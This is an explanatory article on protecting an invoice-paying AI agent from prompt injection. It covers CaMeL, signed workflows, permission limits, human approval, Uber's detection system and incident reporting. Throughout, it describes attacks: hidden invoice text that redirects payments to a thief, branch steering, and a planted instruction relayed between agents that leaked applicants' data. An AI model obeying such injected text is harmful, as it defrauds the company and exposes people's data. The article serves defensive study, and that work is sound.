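Developers train models to resist instructions in the material they read, and newer models are much better at it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 949 simulated tasks containing attacks. Without other defences, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. PromptArmor's attacks sometimes succeeded even against the newer Fable 5.2. A good model will therefore probably ignore the text in the foundry's invoice, but the company can't rely on that.

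The company could also run a filter that looks for injected instructions before the agent reads anything. This invoice is a hard case for a filter because real suppliers change banks and tell their customers by email. If the filter catches invisible text, the attacker can put the same notice in visible text.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) both report that testers who adapt their attacks to a defence have defeated many published filters. An attacker can reword a message as often as necessary, so a filter has to recognise an unlimited number of wordings. A rule that the agent may pay only the 300 accounts on the supplier register doesn't depend on the wording. In the 2026 paper, the only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked the model's answers before the user received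 them. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

### What the agent's account can do

The agent needs to read the invoice mailbox and the contracts and to prepare payments, but not to release money or change suppliers' bank details. If the company gives the agent only the permissions it needs, the attack fails even if the model treats the whole notice as genuine. The payment system rejects the agent's attempt to update the account number, and any payment the agent prepares goes to the foundry's old account.

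*SoK* (2026), a review of security for agents that buy and pay, recommends keeping the credentials that move money away from the model and enforcing spending limits where those credentials are used. A limit of €50,000 per payment and €200,000 a day would allow the foundry's bill. The review also recommends monitoring cumulative spending, because an attacker who adds 2% to every invoice would never reach either limit.

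Least privilege helps less if the foundry itself is dishonest. Its account is already on the register, so the foundry only has to use the hidden text to persuade the agent that a price of €49,500 matches the contract.

### CaMeL: a plan made before anyone opens the invoice

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that stops outside text from changing an agent's plan. It builds on an idea Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two models. One plans the work but never sees outside text, while the other reads outside text but can't use any tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) acknowledges a flaw that the DeepMind team found in the 2023 idea. Hidden text could still make the reading model return a false address, and the system would use it. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of information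 came from.

At the machine parts maker, it would work like this:

1. An employee types, "Pay the foundry's latest invoice if it matches the contract." The planning model sees only this request and a list of tools. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, compares the amount with the contract, and prepares the payment.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. When it needs facts from the invoice, it passes the invoice to the reading model, which returns them in a fixed format.
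3. The interpreter labels each value with its source. Anything it derives from an untrusted value is also untrusted.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules and allows or blocks the action.

The hidden text reaches only the reading model. It can't add a step that changes the bank details, because the planning model finished writing the program before the invoice was opened. It can make the reading model return the thief's account number, but that number carries a label showing that it came from an email, so the interpreter blocks the payment.

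The company has to choose its rules carefully. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. That rule would block every invoice payment, because the amount always comes from the supplier. The company would do better to take the account number from its own register and accept the invoice's amount only if it is no higher than the purchase order. *CaMeLoT* also extends CaMeL to check the whole program before it runs, so it could reject a plan that pays before looking at the contract.

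False information can still affect which part of the plan the agent follows. Suppose the program pays if the invoice matches the contract and otherwise asks a person. If the reading model makes the comparison, hidden text may cause it to report a match. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering". The machine parts maker can avoid it by having ordinary code compare the two numbers. The problem is harder for the agents studied in that paper, which operate a computer by looking at the screen. A fake cookie notice can lead such an agent to click on an advertisement, and there is no simple rule for telling good clicks from bad ones.

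CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with it and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent included the planted text in its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The same could happen if the machine parts maker had one agent for mail and another for payments. The researchers' solution sends untrusted data between agents through a separate channel that the planning model can't see. Across their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channel.

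### How much usefulness CaMeL costs

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an early result from CaMeL's designers, in which CaMeL completed 67% of the simulated office tasks in AgentDojo. The designers later raised this to 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without CaMeL.

Other researchers measured larger losses. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test on professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the system the paper proposes. That system's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test and were comparing it with their own product, so the result may understate CaMeL's performance. Foerster and colleagues' screen-operating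 agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

CaMeL loses usefulness because the planning model must plan every step in advance. If the foundry writes "same price as last time, less the six cracked ones", an ordinary agent can look up last month's price and the complaint about the cracks. CaMeL can't do that unless the planning model included those steps in its program. Stronger models write better plans, which probably explains why they lose less usefulness. Invoices are also more predictable than most office work, so the machine parts maker can hope for a loss nearer the low end.

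### Authenticated Workflows: a signature and a rule for every request

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, propose checking each request an agent makes, however the model arrived at it. Every agent and tool has its own secret key. To prepare a payment, the agent sends the payee, the amount, the name of the rules that apply and a digital signature covering all three. A checkpoint at the payment system then does three things:

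1. It verifies the signature, which shows which agent sent the request and that nobody has altered it.
2. It confirms that nobody has substituted different rules.
3. It applies the rules to the payee and the amount.

When rules from different parts of the company differ, the strictest one applies. If the company allows payments of up to €100,000 and the purchasing department allows up to €50,000, the limit is €50,000. The checkpoint can also require signed proof that an earlier step, such as the contract check, took place.

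The payment to the thief would pass the signature check, because the agent did send the request. The checkpoint's rules would then block it, because the thief's account isn't on the register. The signature therefore adds little protection against prompt injection, though it stops an attacker on the network from changing the amount or sending the same request twice. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found a similar limit in Google's protocol for payments by agents, where signatures secured the payment but not the agent's decision to make it.

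Rajagopalan and Rao's guarantees assume that nobody can forge a signature without the key, that the central services holding the keys, rules and logs are trustworthy, and that the checkpoints work correctly and can't be bypassed. The assumption about central services is the most worrying. Stryker's attackers reportedly created a new Global Administrator account for themselves, and the October attacker at LiteLLM held an owner's token. Someone with that much access at the machine parts maker could add the thief's account to the register, and the payment would then pass every check.

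The company also has to write the rules, and the system treats a missing rule as no restriction. If the company forgot to limit payees, the agent could send correctly signed payments to anyone.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system stopped every attack in 174 test cases without blocking anything legitimate, usually adding less than a millisecond per check. However, they ran the tests themselves, and Rajagopalan works for the security company MACAW. The 174 cases also cover only 18 attack variants, repeated across different software.

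The design by Weng and colleagues leaves the agent less freedom. An employee signs a list of steps in advance, and a controller releases them one at a time, blocking any request that doesn't fit the current step. If the finance manager signed an instruction to pay the foundry up to €48,000 at its registered account, the agent could make no other payment. The design suits a monthly payment run, but it doesn't cover agents that decide for themselves which tools to explore.

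### A person who approves the payment

*GreyZone* (2026) describes a test that closely resembles the foundry's invoice case. Researchers hid an instruction in an invoice note and asked a banking assistant to pay the bill. In one run the assistant selected someone other than the registered supplier, then asked the user to confirm, which left the user as the last defence.

People aren't a reliable last defence. In an Anthropic study, most developers approved a dangerous command. Willison has the same worry about CaMeL, because people who see too many requests start approving all of them.

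Hidden text can also make the agent write a reassuring summary, so the person approving a payment needs information that the model didn't write. The payment system itself should show the account number on the invoice beside the one on the register and highlight any difference. If they differ, someone should phone the foundry on the number already on file, since the phone number on the invoice may be the attacker's.

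*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends limiting approvals in time and scope, and using them to supplement fixed rules, not replace them. Approval of the €48,000 payment might cover only that payment and expire that evening. If the payee isn't on the register, the system should refuse the payment, no matter who approves it, until a second employee has updated the register.

### Detecting attacks at Uber

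A company can also watch its agents for signs of an attack. The best evidence on how well this works comes from *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detection system that ran at Uber for more than ten months. It covered over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, mostly from programming assistants. Software on each computer collected the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and its use of tools. One AI model quickly screened each session, and a second investigated anything suspicious, with access to the tools' source code, known attack methods and company policy.

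| Where Li and colleagues tested it | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Their own benchmark, based on company work | 28 of 42 | 0 in 260 harmless tasks |
| AgentDojo | 38 of 38 | 3 in 55 harmless tasks |
| Uber's daily operations | Unknown | 49% of alerts |

ADR raised no false alarms on the benchmark's 260 harmless tasks, while three competing systems each raised between 30 and 40. That is impressive, but a system with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would still have about a 7% chance of raising none. ADR also caught only one of the five attacks that abused an agent's permissions, the kind that most threatens a payment agent.

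At Uber, 34% of the alerts that reached analysts were real problems, most often exposed passwords and keys. Another 17% came from harmless activity, mainly by the company's own security testers, and the remaining 49% were false alarms. Nobody knows how many attacks the system missed in daily use, because analysts reviewed only the sessions it flagged.

Uber's software collected its data once an hour. On that schedule, the machine parts maker might not learn of the foundry's invoice until after paying it. Detection can't replace a check before payment, but it would still help the company find other invoices from the same attacker.

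### Ten attacks in a million sessions

Real attacks are rare, which makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose a company has one million agent sessions, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. It will catch about 10 attacks, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless sessions, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At ten minutes each, checking every alarm would take nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person.

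| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | About 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 10 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | About 10 | 50% |

Catching all 10 attacks instead of 99% of them would barely change these shares. A much higher share of the alerts Uber's analysts saw were real, probably because exposed passwords are far more common than 10 attacks in a million sessions.

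Some detectors have false-alarm rates much higher than 1%. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2025) trained a model mostly on attack examples and tested it on 30 records of agents at work. The model labelled 10 of the 15 harmless records malicious, including one of an agent that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. An agent that handles invoices does similar work every day.

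The machine parts maker can avoid most false alarms by watching for payments to unregistered accounts rather than for suspicious behaviour in general. If three suppliers a month ask to change their bank details, the alarm will go off about three times a month, and a phone call can settle each one.

### Logs and recovery

If the payment to the thief goes through anyway, the company should first call its bank, because the chance of getting the money back falls quickly. It should then suspend the agent's account and search the logs for every payment the agent has prepared since the attacker's first email.

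Those logs need to include the invoice as it arrived, the values the model extracted, the rule that allowed the payment and who approved it. The company should keep them where the agent can't change them. Pustozerova and colleagues also recommend recording what an agent reads from and writes to its memory. If the agent saved the thief's account number there, it might try to use that number for next month's invoice too, so the company has to restore the memory from a copy made before the attack.

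Meanwhile, the suppliers still need to be paid. At ten minutes each, 400 invoices a month take about 67 hours, which two employees could manage part-time as long as someone still knows how to process invoices.

### Reporting an agent incident

After an ordinary breach, a company reports how the intruder got in, which weakness they used and what data is missing. In the case of the foundry's invoice, nobody broke into the company. The agent used its own account for the kind of work it was supposed to do, and each part of the system may have worked as its makers intended.

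Investigators therefore have to reconstruct the steps that led to the payment. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the model's full input at each step, since some of it may be lost when the agent finishes. They also distinguish the independence a company planned to give its agent from the independence the agent actually had. For example, the machine parts maker's documents might require approval for every payment, while the finance department had switched off that requirement for amounts below €50,000. The report should also state whether the agent was acting with an employee's permissions or its own.

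The legal duties fit such incidents poorly. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised system doesn't trigger this duty unless harm results. A flaw like EchoLeak would therefore fall outside it unless it caused harm of a kind the Act lists. Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but the main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

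An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act, which concentrates on uses such as hiring and credit checks on individuals. Other European rules may matter more. If the attack exposes personal data, the company generally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. Larger machinery makers may also fall under the NIS2 directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. To work out what its agent did in that time, a company needs to have decided what to log before the attack.

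Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident just to make a competitor disclose confidential information in a detailed report. They suggest using broad categories in public reports and keeping the detailed evidence for investigators. They also point to European aviation, which makes reporting compulsory and protects the people who report. A similar arrangement might persuade companies to report failed attacks, such as a blocked invoice.

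### What official frameworks ask for and what companies do

The US standards agency NIST published a draft Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and preparing for attacks that use AI. The profile is voluntary. It describes results to aim for, such as knowing which AI systems the company has and what they can access, but leaves the methods to the company.

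OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, has a more specific list of the ten main risks for AI agents. The first three are attackers changing an agent's goal, misuse of its tools, and abuse of its identity and privileges. All three could arise from the foundry's invoice. The list is also voluntary, but it would give the company the most practical help with this agent. The AI Act is binding and will require logs, human oversight and cybersecurity, but only for high-risk systems.

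Surveys suggest that many companies are still in the early stages of adopting AI. Weng and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 organisations, in which 88% used AI but nearly two-thirds were still experimenting or running pilots. McKinsey paid for the survey itself and sells advice on adopting AI.

The Ponemon Institute carried out a 2025 study, paid for by IBM, of 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM sells security products, and the 97% is based on only 78 organisations, all of which had already had a breach, so it can't stand for companies in general. But it fits the 2026 scan that found unprotected LiteLLM servers, which is better evidence because it measured what companies had done, not what they said in a survey. The frameworks rank access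 control near the top, and many companies seem to lack it.

### Whether the agent is still worth having

The obvious objection is that these restrictions remove most of the labor savings the company bought the agent for. The agent can't release money, change a bank account or depart from its plan, and a person has to review what it prepares. Someone also has to write and update the rules. Tallam and Miller warn that large companies could end up with hundreds of overlapping rules, and that using two models makes the system slower and more expensive.

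Tallam and Miller propose stricter controls only where the danger is greater. An agent could read a calendar after a basic check, but moving a file might need a quick confirmation if untrusted text was involved, and a bank transfer would always need the full checks and approval. This is sensible, though they work for a start-up in the field and did not test the proposal with CaMeL.

Most of the work on invoices is reading and matching, which the controls still let the agent do. Suppose the agent prepares 360 of the 400 invoices correctly, and an employee spends half a minute approving each. The other 40 take ten minutes each by hand. The total is just under 10 hours a month, compared with 67 if employees did all 400 by hand. If CaMeL made the agent fail on another 80 invoices, the total would rise to about 22 hours, and the company would still save two-thirds of the work. If each approval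 also took two minutes, the total would still be under 30 hours.

The objection is stronger for open-ended work. An agent that looks for new suppliers and negotiates prices has to read unfamiliar websites and change its plan as it learns. CaMeL prevents this, and Weng and colleagues exclude it. The machine parts maker could let such an agent search and draft offers without access to the company's contracts or bank account, and have an employee send the offers. Text on a supplier's website then couldn't cause the agent to sign a deal, but the agent would be less useful than one that could close a deal overnight.
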